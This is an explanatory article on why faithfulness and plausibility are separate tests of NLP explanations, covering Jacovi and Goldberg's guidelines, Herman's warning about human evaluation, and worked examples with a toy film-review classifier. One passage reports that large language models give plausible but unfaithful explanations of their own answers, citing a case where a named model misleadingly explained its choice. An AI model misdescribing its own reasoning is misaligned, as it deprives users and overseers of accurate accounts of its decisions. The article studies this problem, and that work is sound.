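# Faithfulness and plausibility as separate tests of explanations in natural language processing

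## Two questions to ask of an explanation

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that handle human language, such as translators and question-answering systems. Most of these programs are now neural networks, which learn from examples and store what they learn as large collections of numbers that nobody can read as rules. People who build or use them therefore want explanations, meaning anything offered to show why a model gave a particular output. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached the output, and plausible if it convinces the people who read it. Between about 2017 and 2021, researchers came to treat these as separate properties that need separate tests, and criticised earlier work for confusing them. The mistake is easy to make because almost nobody can tell whether a convincing explanation is accurate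 just by reading it.

### A film-review classifier

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, usually with a degree of confidence. In sentiment classification, the text might be a film review and the label "positive" or "negative". Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, describe a very simple classifier. It counts how often each word appears in the review, multiplies each count by that word's weight, and adds up the results. It then passes the sum through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. That value is the confidence that the review is positive. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example reviews as closely as possible.

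A word can get a large weight this way without expressing any opinion. When Wang and Culotta fitted such a classifier to sentences from film reviews, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" received large positive weights, but so did "spielberg", because many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews. The surname of Steven Seagal, a martial-arts film actor, counted more heavily towards "negative" than "failure" did. To separate such accidents from real evidence, Wang and Culotta looked for similar sentences with a different word in the same place, pairing "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin". Both are positive, which suggests that the name does not make the sentence favourable.

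An invented classifier of the same kind is small enough to work out on paper. Suppose that nearly all the favourable reviews in its training set concern films by one director, Lindqvist. Her name ends up with a weight of 2.4. Words of praise have little left to contribute, so "funny" gets 0.3 and "warm" 0.2. Words of complaint keep their force, with −1.7 for "dull" and −1.4 for "lifeless", while "slow" gets −0.1 and every other word zero. Now the classifier receives this review:

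> Lindqvist has made a warm, funny film about a slow summer.

The sum is 2.8 and the confidence is 94%, so the label is "positive", which is correct. Removing the name lowers the confidence to 60%, while removing only "warm" and "funny" lowers it to 91%. The classifier gets the right answer almost entirely because of the director's name.

### Forms of explanation

A film distributor using this classifier might ask why it labeled the review positive, and the answer could take any of several forms.

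A **heat-map** scores the importance of every word in the input and displays the scores as shading. Here "Lindqvist" would be dark, "funny" and "warm" faint, and most of the sentence blank. In the invented classifier, the weights can serve as the scores. A neural network has no such list of word weights, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to estimate one. A researcher can delete or mask each word and record how the output changes, or calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the word. A researcher can also display attention weights, which many neural networks compute to weight their internal representations of the input words. These methods can give different scores for the same decision.

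A **highlight** drops the scores and keeps only a set of words, in this case perhaps just "Lindqvist". According to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, a highlight should be compact and sufficient to explain the prediction, and it is comprehensive if it also includes the rest of the relevant evidence. The name alone would give 92% confidence, so it does well on compactness and sufficiency. A comprehensive highlight would add "funny" and "warm". People can make highlights too. If an annotator marks "warm" and "funny" as the reason for the label "positive", researchers call that highlight a human rationale.

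A **free-text explanation** is a justification in ordinary language that can use words not found in the input, such as "The reviewer liked the film's warmth and humour." Some systems produce these with a separate text generator trained on explanations people have written. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that this approach favours plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. The generator may well produce the sentence about warmth and humour because people write similar explanations for such reviews, regardless of how the classifier used the director's name.

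The last form is **a simpler model** that imitates the original and that a person can follow. For the invented classifier, it could be a short list of rules: if the review contains "Lindqvist", answer positive; otherwise, if it contains "dull" or "lifeless", answer negative; otherwise, answer positive. The simpler model may try to imitate the original on all inputs or only on inputs close to a particular one. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, does the latter. Its simple model assigns a weight to each word, so its results usually appear as a heat-map. The forms therefore overlap, and very different procedures can produce the same form.

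### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

Researchers also sort explanations by when they arise. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model, as with LIME and the rule list above. Other models are designed to supply an explanation along with the prediction. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) calls such models self-explanatory, though "inherently interpretable" is the older and more common term. The invented classifier arguably qualifies, since the weights its heat-map would show are the same ones that produce the label.

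Classifying an explanation as built-in or post-hoc does little to establish that it is faithful, because experts can classify the same explanation either way. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2018 for inherently interpretable models, roughly on the ground that built-in explanations are faithful and post-hoc ones are suspect. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim about a model that somebody has to verify. They cite attention mechanisms, which researchers had considered inherently interpretable before a run of papers in 2019 cast doubt on whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's decisions. Lyu and colleagues classify the analysis of attention as a post-hoc method.

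### The two properties, one at a time

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They use "interpretation" and "explanation" interchangeably. "Reasoning process" can simply mean the steps that lead from the text to the label.

Faithfulness concerns the information a model uses, which can be much less than the information it contains. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a translation program whose internal numbers encode the grammatical structure of a sentence. The program may translate without using that structure, and an explanation that appealed to it would then be unfaithful, whatever readers thought of the explanation.

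Plausibility, by contrast, depends on the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical diagnosis explained in technical terms, which a lay person may find convincing even though a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. They note that most studies measure plausibility either by asking people for ratings or by comparing the explanation with one written by a person, and neither method involves looking inside the model.

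Faithfulness and plausibility depend on different facts, so an explanation can have both, only one, or neither. The table shows four highlights for the invented classifier, one for each combination. The example with both properties requires a second review that does not mention the director.

| Review and output | Highlight | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dull, lifeless film about a long summer." Negative, 96% | dull, lifeless | Yes | Yes |
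| "Lindqvist has made a warm, funny film about a slow summer." Positive, 94% | Lindqvist | Yes | No |
| The same review | warm, funny | No | Yes |
| The same review | about, summer | No | No |

In the review of the dull film, the two highlighted words are the only ones with any weight, and a person would pick them too. "Lindqvist" accurately explains the other decision, but most readers will think the classifier has malfunctioned, since naming a director is not praise. An engineer who has seen classifiers pick up shortcuts might believe it at once. A human annotator would mark "warm, funny", but removing those words lowers the classifier's confidence by only three percentage points. The words in "about, summer" have zero weight and would persuade nobody. The yes-or-no entries are a simplification, because faithfulness and plausibility both come in degrees. Even "warm, funny" is slightly faithful,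 since those words have a small effect on the classifier.

None of this depends on whether the label is correct. The classifier was right about the Lindqvist film but for a bad reason, which a faithful explanation reveals. Knowing the reason helps a user predict errors on other films. Suppose a critic writes, "Lindqvist has made a dull film about a slow summer." The sum is now 0.6 and the output is "positive", with 65% confidence. A distributor who had seen the highlight "Lindqvist" could have predicted this error. One who had seen "warm, funny" would have expected the classifier to label the review correctly, and would have trusted it more than before asking for an explanation. Wang and Culotta warn that their classifier would make the same mistake if Spielberg made a bad film.

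The distinction matters more when the hidden reason for a prediction is a person's race or gender. Lyu and colleagues cite work on predicting reoffending, college admission and credit in which an unfaithful explanation can conceal a model's use of such features and leave users believing the model is harmless.

Large language models now explain their own answers, and Herrewijnen and colleagues describe these explanations as "highly plausible, questionably faithful". Some evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from the best-performing models corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions other models had made about their behaviour, though Claude Opus 4.5 still gave a highly misleading explanation on one dilemma about pedestrians.

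### Rival names and a mistaken origin

The terms took some years to settle, and older papers are hard to follow without a list of equivalents, which Jacovi and Goldberg give in a footnote. Some writers call plausibility "persuasiveness", the term used by Bernease Herman, who in 2017 contrasted persuasive explanations with descriptive ones. The footnote pairs "human-interpretability" with readability, which differs from plausibility because a reader can understand an explanation without believing it.

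Faithfulness goes by several other names. Some authors call a faithful explanation "descriptive" or "trustworthy", or refer to its "descriptive accuracy" or, more loosely, its "accountability". "Trustworthy" is a poor choice because it suggests that readers trust the explanation, and they can trust an unfaithful one too. The footnote lists "transparency", "robustness" and "fidelity" as related terms. Many papers just say "explainability" and assume that an explanation must be faithful.

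"Fidelity" has a narrower technical use. When the explanation is itself a model, fidelity is the rate at which it reproduces the original model's decisions. If the rule list for the film classifier gives the same label as the classifier on 960 reviews out of 1,000, its fidelity is 96%. This measures whether the two models' outputs match, not how each model produces them. Suppose Lindqvist casts the same actor in every film and critics always mention both names. A rule list that checks for the actor's name would then have the same fidelity as one that checks for the director's, even though the classifier gives the actor's name no weight.

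Faithfulness and plausibility have since become the standard pair of tests. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), has a separate subsection on evaluating each. Sun keeps both and adds a third property, utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user achieve some goal.

The same footnote gives an origin for the term "faithful interpretability" that later writers should not repeat. Jacovi and Goldberg say that, to their knowledge, the term was coined in *Harvey Friedman's Research on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a book edited by Harrington, Morley and colleagues (1985). The book is about mathematical logic. Its chapters cover subjects such as nonstandard models, intuitionistic set theory and the complexity of real functions, and none is about explaining a machine's predictions.

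Logicians do speak of faithful interpretations, but they mean a relation between two formal theories. An interpretation, in this sense, translates the sentences of a theory S into the language of a theory T in such a way that every theorem of S becomes a theorem of T. Engler and Zayton (2026), in *Rigid Theories*, give the standard definition of a faithful one. Writing f(φ) for the translation of a sentence φ, and ⊢ for "proves", they require that for every φ

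S ⊢ φ if and only if T ⊢ f(φ).

The translation must therefore not turn a sentence that S cannot prove into a theorem of T. Suppose S is the axioms for groups, T is the same axioms plus xy = yx, and the translation leaves every sentence unchanged. Every theorem of S is also a theorem of T, so this is an interpretation. It is not faithful, because T proves xy = yx and S does not.

This is very probably the sense used in the 1985 book. Visser (2018), in *The Small-Is-Very-Small Principle*, attributes to Friedman a theorem about when a theory that interprets another must also interpret it faithfully, and refers the reader to Smoryński's chapter in that book. The phrase also predates the book. A notice in a logic journal, *Steven Orey. Relative interpretations* (1975), lists a 1962 paper by Feferman, Kreisel and Orey with "faithful interpretations" in its title. The correction does not weaken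 Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. Their footnote also credits the 2016 paper on LIME with reinforcing the term, and that paper, at least, is about explaining what a classifier does.

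## An early warning about human evaluation

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), Bernease Herman of the University of Washington argued that if researchers judge explanations by how people respond to them, the field may gradually fill with explanations that suit people but misdescribe models. The position paper reports no experiment. It distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations, describes how misleading explanations could accumulate without anyone intending it, and proposes two ways to prevent this.

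### The practice Herman was answering

In 2017 researchers had no agreed way to measure whether an explanation was good. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that most evaluation relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted evaluations into three types by how much each involves people.

In an application-grounded evaluation, people use the explanation while doing the real job. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it for that, and the researcher checks whether they do better. This tests whether the system serves its purpose, but it takes a lot of time and expert labour.

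A human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an input and its explanation, a task known as forward simulation.

A functionally grounded evaluation has no human participants. Instead, the researcher measures a proxy for quality, such as the size of a decision tree (a flowchart of questions leading to an answer). Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best once experiments with people have validated the proxy.

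Herman complained that researchers built explanations to one standard and judged them by another. They designed most methods to keep complexity low, and she notes that the LIME paper explicitly uses complexity as a proxy for interpretability. They then tested the explanations on users, whose understanding and trust depend on much more than length. A method could do well in such a test for reasons its designers had never considered, and they had not measured how much accuracy it lost.

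She probably overstated how common user studies were. She writes that the field had "championed" them, but *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018), which appeared a few weeks after her paper, reports that few studies had used human subjects to assess explanations. Her argument works better as a forecast of what would happen once user studies became more common.

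### Descriptive and persuasive strategies

Herman mostly discusses explanations that are themselves simple models, such as rule lists and decision trees. She calls the type of model an explanation vehicle, and the type can include a size limit, as in "decision trees of depth less than 10". The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests it can apply before giving an answer. An explanation strategy is a vehicle plus everything else needed to produce the explanation, including the quantity that the method is designed to minimise or maximise.

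A **descriptive strategy** produces the explanation with the greatest possible fidelity to the original model, given the vehicle. If f(xᵢ) is the model's output for input xᵢ and g(xᵢ) is the explanation's, the method might minimise the mean squared error over n inputs:

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²

Herman treats "high-fidelity" and "faithful" as synonyms, but the formula compares only outputs. An explanation can have a very small error and still give the wrong reasons, as with the rule list that checks for an actor's name.

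A **persuasive strategy** gives up some fidelity to fit an explanation to what its user knows, expects or prefers, or to how much a person can take in at once. Herman says that limiting complexity is one of the most common persuasive strategies. Cutting a list of 200 rules to five is persuasive in her sense even if the five rules convince nobody. Her category is therefore wider than plausibility, although Jacovi and Goldberg later treated "persuasiveness" as another name for plausibility.

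Herman links descriptive explanations to the ethical aim of transparency, and persuasive ones to the aims of trust and understanding. She asks when it becomes unethical to manipulate an explanation to persuade users better, and leaves the question open. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) quoted the question in *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of the field, and answered that it is unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations.

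### How the field could drift

Suppose two teams build explanation methods for the film-review classifier. For the review of Lindqvist's warm, funny film, one method highlights "Lindqvist" and the other highlights "warm" and "funny". The teams show both explanations to film distributors, who prefer the words of praise because they would read the review that way themselves. The second team publishes its high ratings, and the first team's paper is rejected. The next year, other researchers start from the published method and keep whatever made it popular. After a few rounds, every published method highlights words of praise, though no one has cheated. Those words matter little to the classifier, but none of the researchers has checked this.

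Herman describes the same process in general terms. Users understand and trust a model better when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation eventually scores higher for matching them even though it has become less faithful. Only the best-scoring methods get published, and later researchers imitate them without knowing which features produced the scores. By then nobody can tell how much accuracy the field has lost. Herman calls the source of the problem "implicit human cognitive bias", which includes both expectations that vary from user to user and any habits of mind that all users share.

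This would also undermine one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposals. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and a score in each cell. One cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. A learning algorithm would then search the table for hidden factors that make explanations work. Herman agrees that the analysis is worth doing, but points out that an unbalanced choice of methods, tasks and measures would skew the result. If the table included only methods that had already pleased users, the algorithm might find little besides the factors that make users like an explanation.

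Herman thinks this bias is less of a problem in machine translation, which also uses human judges. Researchers there aim to match human performance, so a system that learns what people like is at least moving towards that goal. An explanation, however, is supposed to describe a machine, which may work in a way that no user would expect.

The argument is plausible, but Herman supplies little evidence for it. She writes that "studies have shown" the effect of users' expectations but cites none, and a few paragraphs later she makes the same point only conditionally, with an "if". Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly hypothesize that experts may prefer a larger model that "confirms facts they know" to a smaller, more opaque one. Better evidence that people can find a bad explanation persuasive now comes from two 2026 studies cited by Herrewijnen and colleagues, in which people often found language models'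 explanations of their own answers convincing even when the answers were wrong. The claim about publication is harder to test because it requires comparing published methods with those that reviewers rejected or researchers abandoned, and Herman does not make that comparison.

Her mechanism also threatens some user studies more than others, especially those that ask people which explanation they prefer. Forward simulation offers some protection, because participants have to predict what the model does. The classifier labels "Lindqvist has made a dull film about a slow summer" positive, but a participant who sees "dull" highlighted will probably predict "negative" and be wrong. The protection disappears when the model gives the answer people would expect, as it does for the warm, funny film.

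### Describing first and simplifying later

One of Herman's remedies is to divide the work into two steps. The researcher first builds the most accurate explanation that the vehicle allows, using features people can understand but without trying to keep it short. The researcher then alters it to suit the user. Her example uses CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees. CART might produce a tree of depth 40, too complex for anyone to follow, and the researcher would then delete everything below depth 10. If each question has two possible answers, a tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 endpoints, while one of depth 40 could have about a trillion.

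This lets the researcher measure how much the simplification reduces agreement with the original model. If the full tree agrees with the model on 98% of reviews and the shortened tree on 90%, the reduction is eight percentage points. Evaluating the first step is also cheaper because it needs no human participants.

Herman does not say how large a loss would be acceptable. Gilpin and colleagues suggest judging a method at every point of the trade-off, from its most understandable explanation to its most complete one. For the tree, that could mean reporting the fidelity at depths 5, 10, 20 and 40. Gilpin and colleagues took Herman to be warning about a bias towards simple explanations, but she also allows that users may reward an explanation for becoming more complex if it moves closer to what they already believe.

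Dividing the work does not remove the bias, because people still judge the second step and may prefer whichever shortened tree matches what they already believe. The choice of vehicle comes before either step, and publication may already have skewed that choice, by Herman's own argument.

Her example also reveals a problem with her definitions. CART builds a tree from the top down and chooses each question without looking ahead. Given the same data and settings, growing a tree to depth 40 and cutting it at depth 10 therefore produces the same tree as stopping at depth 10. Herman lets a vehicle include a size limit, so the tree that stopped at depth 10 would come from a descriptive strategy. She classes the identical tree as persuasive if somebody cut it from a larger one, so a reader who has only the tree cannot tell which label applies.

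### Putting the user into the formula

Herman's other remedy is to write the user's traits into the objective, the quantity that the explanation method minimises. As an example she proposes "user conviction", the tendency of a person or group to trust their own judgement over the explanation. She represents it with a single number C between 0 and 1, and adds this term to the objective:

C Σ (u(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²

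Here u(xᵢ) is the output the user expects for input xᵢ, and g(xᵢ) is again the explanation's output. The term grows as the explanation departs further from the user's expectations, especially if the user is stubborn.

Herman does not write out the rest of the objective. The obvious choice is the squared error from the descriptive strategy, in which case the method minimises

Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² + C Σ (u(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²

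If the explanation can take any value for each input, setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum:

g(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ) + C u(xᵢ)) / (1 + C)

With C = 0 the explanation reproduces the model. With C = 1 it lands halfway between the model and the user.

For the review of the dull Lindqvist film, the classifier's confidence in "positive" is 65%. Suppose a distributor expects it to be 5%. With C = 0.5 the explanation gives 45%, and with C = 1 it gives 35%. In both cases the distributor would wrongly conclude that the classifier labels the review negative.

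This deliberately introduces the distortion Herman warned about, though a researcher can measure its size by setting C to zero, running the method again and comparing the results. Herman acknowledges that any trait the formula omits will still bias the results unnoticed, that finding out what users know is expensive and the answer will be incomplete, and that objectives with several competing parts are hard to optimise. She does not explain how to measure C, or why a stubborn user should get a less accurate explanation instead of a better argument.

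Recent experiments suggest that the objective must still reward fidelity, because improving plausibility does not necessarily improve fidelity. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), two training objectives improved plausibility more consistently than they improved the fidelity of some explanations. A third made models more robust to misleading shortcuts but reduced fidelity. This evidence is indirect because the training changed the models themselves, while Herman wanted to change only the explanations.

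### What became of the paper

Herman presented the paper on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, at a symposium of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In October 2019 she withdrew it from arXiv, the server where researchers post their papers. The listing in the symposium's proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), now carries her comment that she is "not happy with the writing and presentation of these ideas". She did not say that the ideas were wrong. One problem with the writing is her inconsistent use of "functional". In her introduction, researchers measure "functional" interpretability with user studies, but when she explains how to divide the work, "functional" metrics are the ones that need no people.

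In the same comment, Herman said she hoped to submit an extended version in 2020. It seems never to have appeared. In September 2025, her page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed no such paper, and her later titles concern subjects such as algorithmic fairness and privacy. The page also omits the 2017 paper, so it may have missed the extended version.

Zachary Lipton raised the concern before Herman. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits him with warning that researchers can optimise post-hoc explanations for plausibility and so obscure how a model decides. Herman cites the 2016 version of a paper by Lipton, though for a different point.

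Researchers have kept citing her, sometimes without heeding her warning. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes her dilemma between faithful and easily understood explanations, then reports an apparent consensus that good explanations overlap with human intuitions, the quality she feared evaluations would reward. Jacovi and Goldberg cited her paper three times in 2020, within months of its withdrawal. They used it as a source for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, and did not discuss her argument about publication. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student* (2024) still lists the withdrawn paper in its references and gives its date as 2019.

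## The charge of conflation and the five guidelines

Herman warned in 2017 that using people to evaluate explanations could mislead the field. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that many papers did not clearly distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, that some conflated the two, and that most never named the one they were evaluating. They gave no count, but they named seven papers as examples in two footnotes. Although several of these papers are more careful than the charge suggests, the underlying complaint was reasonable. The five guidelines that Jacovi and Goldberg proposed in response have been influential.

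### A judge who believes the explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The judge assumes that the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. If it cites the defendant's earlier convictions when the model relied mostly on the defendant's postcode, the judge will treat the prediction as if it rested on the criminal record, and the defence will see no reason to object. An absurd explanation might at least make the judge suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

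Researchers contribute to the conflation of plausibility with faithfulness if they test whether people like an explanation and then report only that it is "good". A company that sells software to courts and a judge who uses it may both take "good" to mean "accurate". Expertise may not help much. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts tended to trust explanations too much.

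### The papers in the footnotes

Three of the seven papers are accused of conflation. The best known, Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), introduced SHAP, a method for scoring how much each input contributed to an output. Its scoring rule comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payment among players who earned it together. The rule adds the players one at a time, records how much the payment changes at each step, and averages each player's changes over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only this rule satisfies three conditions they consider desirable. One condition is that the scores and a baseline add up to the model's output.

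They then compared SHAP with human judgement. They asked 52 crowd workers to divide the credit among three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earned $5 between them, because the best score set the payment. The Shapley rule averages what each man adds across the possible joining orders. If the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. If the second joins first, he adds $4 and the first adds $1. The averages are $3 for the first man, $2 for the second and nothing for the third. Another 30 workers divided a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, but 2 for a patient with both. In both tasks, the workers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods tested, including LIME.

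Lundberg and Lee say that this test assumes good explanations will match those of people who understand the model. The assumption has some basis, because the workers knew the whole rule and did not have to guess how an opaque system worked. But their agreement shows only that they found the Shapley division natural. One could also argue for giving the second man no credit, since the group would still have earned $5 without him, and a survey of intuitions cannot settle which answer is more faithful. The charge is therefore partly fair. Lundberg and Lee also ran a test without human judges, in which they masked the pixels that each method had selected for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 and measured how much the network's output changed.

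Two later papers on SHAP repeated the comparison with people. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), 34 participants looked at a decision tree involving fever and cough, and the largest group divided the credit equally, as SHAP does. The study's stated purpose was to confirm that SHAP gives the "most natural" assignment of credit. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports a similar study with 33 people and four simple models, and describes methods that match people's answers as "consistent with human intuition". Both descriptions are fair, because neither is a claim about how an opaque model reaches its predictions.

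The second paper accused of conflation, *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2018), describes a system that answers questions about pictures and explains its answers in words linked to parts of the picture. When the answer is "surfing", for example, the explanation is that the man is riding a wave on a surfboard. Wu and Mooney knew the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. They criticised an earlier system because its explanations did not reflect its processing, and they wanted users to trust a system for the right reasons.

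A 2019 revision of the paper reports human ratings separately from a "faithfulness evaluation". For the ratings, crowd workers judged how well the highlighted regions supported the answer and matched the words, and about 70% of their responses were positive. To measure faithfulness, Wu and Mooney blanked out random parts of each picture and used LIME to estimate which objects had influenced the answer most. They then compared those objects with the ones mentioned in the explanation and found an average similarity of about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. This test depends on how accurate LIME is, but not on anyone's opinion. In one place, Wu and Mooney mistakenly treat the favourable ratings as a sign that the explanations are well connected to the process that produced the answers, even though the raters could not see that process. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the paper with its 2018 date, so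 they may not have read the revision.

The charge is least fair to the third paper. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) say that explanations should show which words the model attends to, even if people would attend to others. Their example closely resembles the Lindqvist review. In a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of the 13 appearances of the surname Kolstad are in posts about electronics, so a topic classifier probably learns to associate the name with electronics. One explanation method marked "Kolstad" as relevant, but a human annotator did not.

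For their main test of topic classifiers, Poerner and colleagues shuffled sentences from different posts and joined them, ten at a time, into hybrid documents. If a classifier labelled a hybrid "electronics", an explanation method was counted as correct when the word it ranked highest came from an electronics post. A randomly chosen word was correct about 20% of the time. One version of LIMSSE, their adaptation of LIME, was correct between 83% and 89% of the time, depending on the classifier. Poerner and colleagues also compared the methods with human annotations, but only "for reference". Lyu and colleagues, who strictly separate faithfulness from plausibility, later listed the hybrid documents among the tests of faithfulness in which researchers know the correct explanation in advance.

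The milder charge, that researchers did not name the property they were evaluating, applies to four papers. It fits *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* well. For this benchmark, Sina Mohseni and Eric Ragan asked ten people to outline the part of each of 100 pictures that mattered most for recognising the object. They then compared these outlines with the areas LIME highlighted when explaining an image classifier. LIME's precision was 0.39 and its recall 0.58, so roughly 39% of what it highlighted lay inside the human outlines, and it covered roughly 58% of the outlined area.

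Mohseni and Ragan attribute the low precision to "irrelevant" regions, such as patches of a picture outside the cat. But if the classifier used those patches, an accurate explanation would have to include them. The scores measure agreement with people, but Mohseni and Ragan present them as a measure of an explanation's quality. They also hope that future methods will agree more closely with the annotations, which is the kind of drift Herman feared.

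Other papers didn't name the property they were testing, but there was little risk of confusion. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) deleted words from newsgroup posts, starting with those an explanation method ranked most important, and recorded how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. This erasure test clearly concerns the model rather than the people reading the explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite it elsewhere in their article as a way of testing faithfulness. They were right that papers often left readers to work out what a score meant, but their evidence that papers outright conflated faithfulness with plausibility is weak.

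### Naming the property and keeping opinions out

The first guideline is to "be explicit in what you evaluate". Researchers should say whether they are testing faithfulness or plausibility and choose a suitable method. People who design explanation methods should say which property they prioritize. If Mohseni and Ragan had called their scores "agreement with human annotators", readers probably would not have mistaken the scores for a measure of accuracy.

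Naming a criterion does not make a test valid, however, since a researcher can label opinion scores "faithfulness". Faithfulness and plausibility may also not cover every criterion. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, are among those accused of not naming their criterion, but they state that they are measuring usefulness. An explanation can be useful for a task whether or not it is accurate or convincing, so they had no reason to choose either of Jacovi and Goldberg's terms.

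The second guideline is that tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's judgement of an explanation's quality, because that judgement measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model, they would not need an explanation. For the same reason, annotators cannot write the correct explanations for a method to learn from.

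This holds when the model is opaque and the reader has only the explanation to go on, but not when researchers have built a model whose workings they know. Lyu and colleagues describe a way to build one with film reviews. The researcher first assigns the labels "positive" and "negative" at random, so that nothing in the reviews predicts them, then changes every article in the positive reviews to "the" and every article in the negative ones to "a". A classifier that does better than chance on these reviews must be using the articles. A faithful highlight has to include them, so the researcher can recognise one that leaves them out as unfaithful.

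The guideline is sounder if it excludes people's opinions of explanations but allows knowledge of how the model works. Lundberg and Lee's crowd workers are a borderline case, since they knew the rule completely but still had to rely on intuition to divide the credit. Forward simulation is also borderline, because participants give no opinion of the explanation.

### Gold labels

Jacovi and Goldberg also want to keep gold labels, the answers that human annotators consider correct, out of tests of faithfulness. An explanation method should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a test that relies on the correct answer brings in people's ideas of what the model should do.

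The invented film classifier labels the review of the dull Lindqvist film "positive" because the director's name outweighs "dull", but the gold label is "negative". A researcher who credits only highlights that support the gold label would accept "dull" and reject "Lindqvist", even though the name led to the output.

Some researchers leave out the cases that a model gets wrong. When Poerner and colleagues compared explanation methods with human annotations, they discarded the 20% to 27% of documents that the classifiers got wrong. Wu and Mooney's test with LIME used only questions that their system answered correctly. The results may be sound for correct predictions, but they do not show how faithful the explanations of errors are, and errors are often what a user most needs to understand.

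Poerner and colleagues also found a way to evaluate explanations of wrong predictions. They trained networks to read the beginning of a sentence and predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. One of their scores requires an explanation to point to the grammatical subject. The other accepts any noun with the number the network predicted, even if the prediction is wrong. If the network predicts "singular" in "the link provided by the editor above encourages", both scores accept "link", but only the second accepts "editor". The second score does not use the gold label, but it still depends on human ideas about grammar. Poerner and colleagues admit that in "few if any events in history are", a network could reasonably take "few" as a sign of the plural, yet the score would reject it because it is not a noun.

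Gold labels do the most damage when they determine which explanation counts as correct, and a total ban on them would also exclude some harmless uses. Arras and colleagues used them to separate correctly classified posts from misclassified ones and to choose which topic the explanation should be about. For a correctly classified post, the gold label and the model's output are the same, so it doesn't matter which is used. For a misclassified post, they asked which words counted for or against the correct topic. This is still a question about the model, though a different one from why it gave the wrong answer. When they deleted the words that counted most strongly against the correct topic, the classifier's accuracy improved.

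### Models that explain themselves

The fourth guideline is not to trust claims that a model is inherently interpretable. Built-in explanations should have to pass the same tests as post-hoc ones. Jacovi and Goldberg mainly have attention in mind.

Meeting this demand achieves little for a simple enough model. In the film classifier, the weight of 2.4 for "Lindqvist" is one of the numbers added to produce the label, so removing the name and recalculating the output would only check the arithmetic. Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

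Some tests of faithfulness even depend on trusting such models. Lyu and colleagues describe researchers who train a logistic regression, like the film classifier, or a decision tree, read off which features matter, and check whether a post-hoc method picks out the same ones. These tests would have no correct answer to compare with if the simple model's own weights or rules couldn't be trusted.

Researchers therefore need a way to decide when to trust a built-in explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not supply one. A reasonable criterion would be whether the explanation covers every step from the input to the output. The film classifier's word weights cover every step except the fixed formula that turns the sum into a confidence. Attention weights leave out the many other calculations that a neural network performs before and after applying them.

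### A heat-map that helps without explaining

The last guideline concerns systems that help people make decisions. Researchers often test such a system's explanations by measuring whether people do better at their task. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating an improvement as evidence of faithfulness, and use an extreme hypothetical case to show why.

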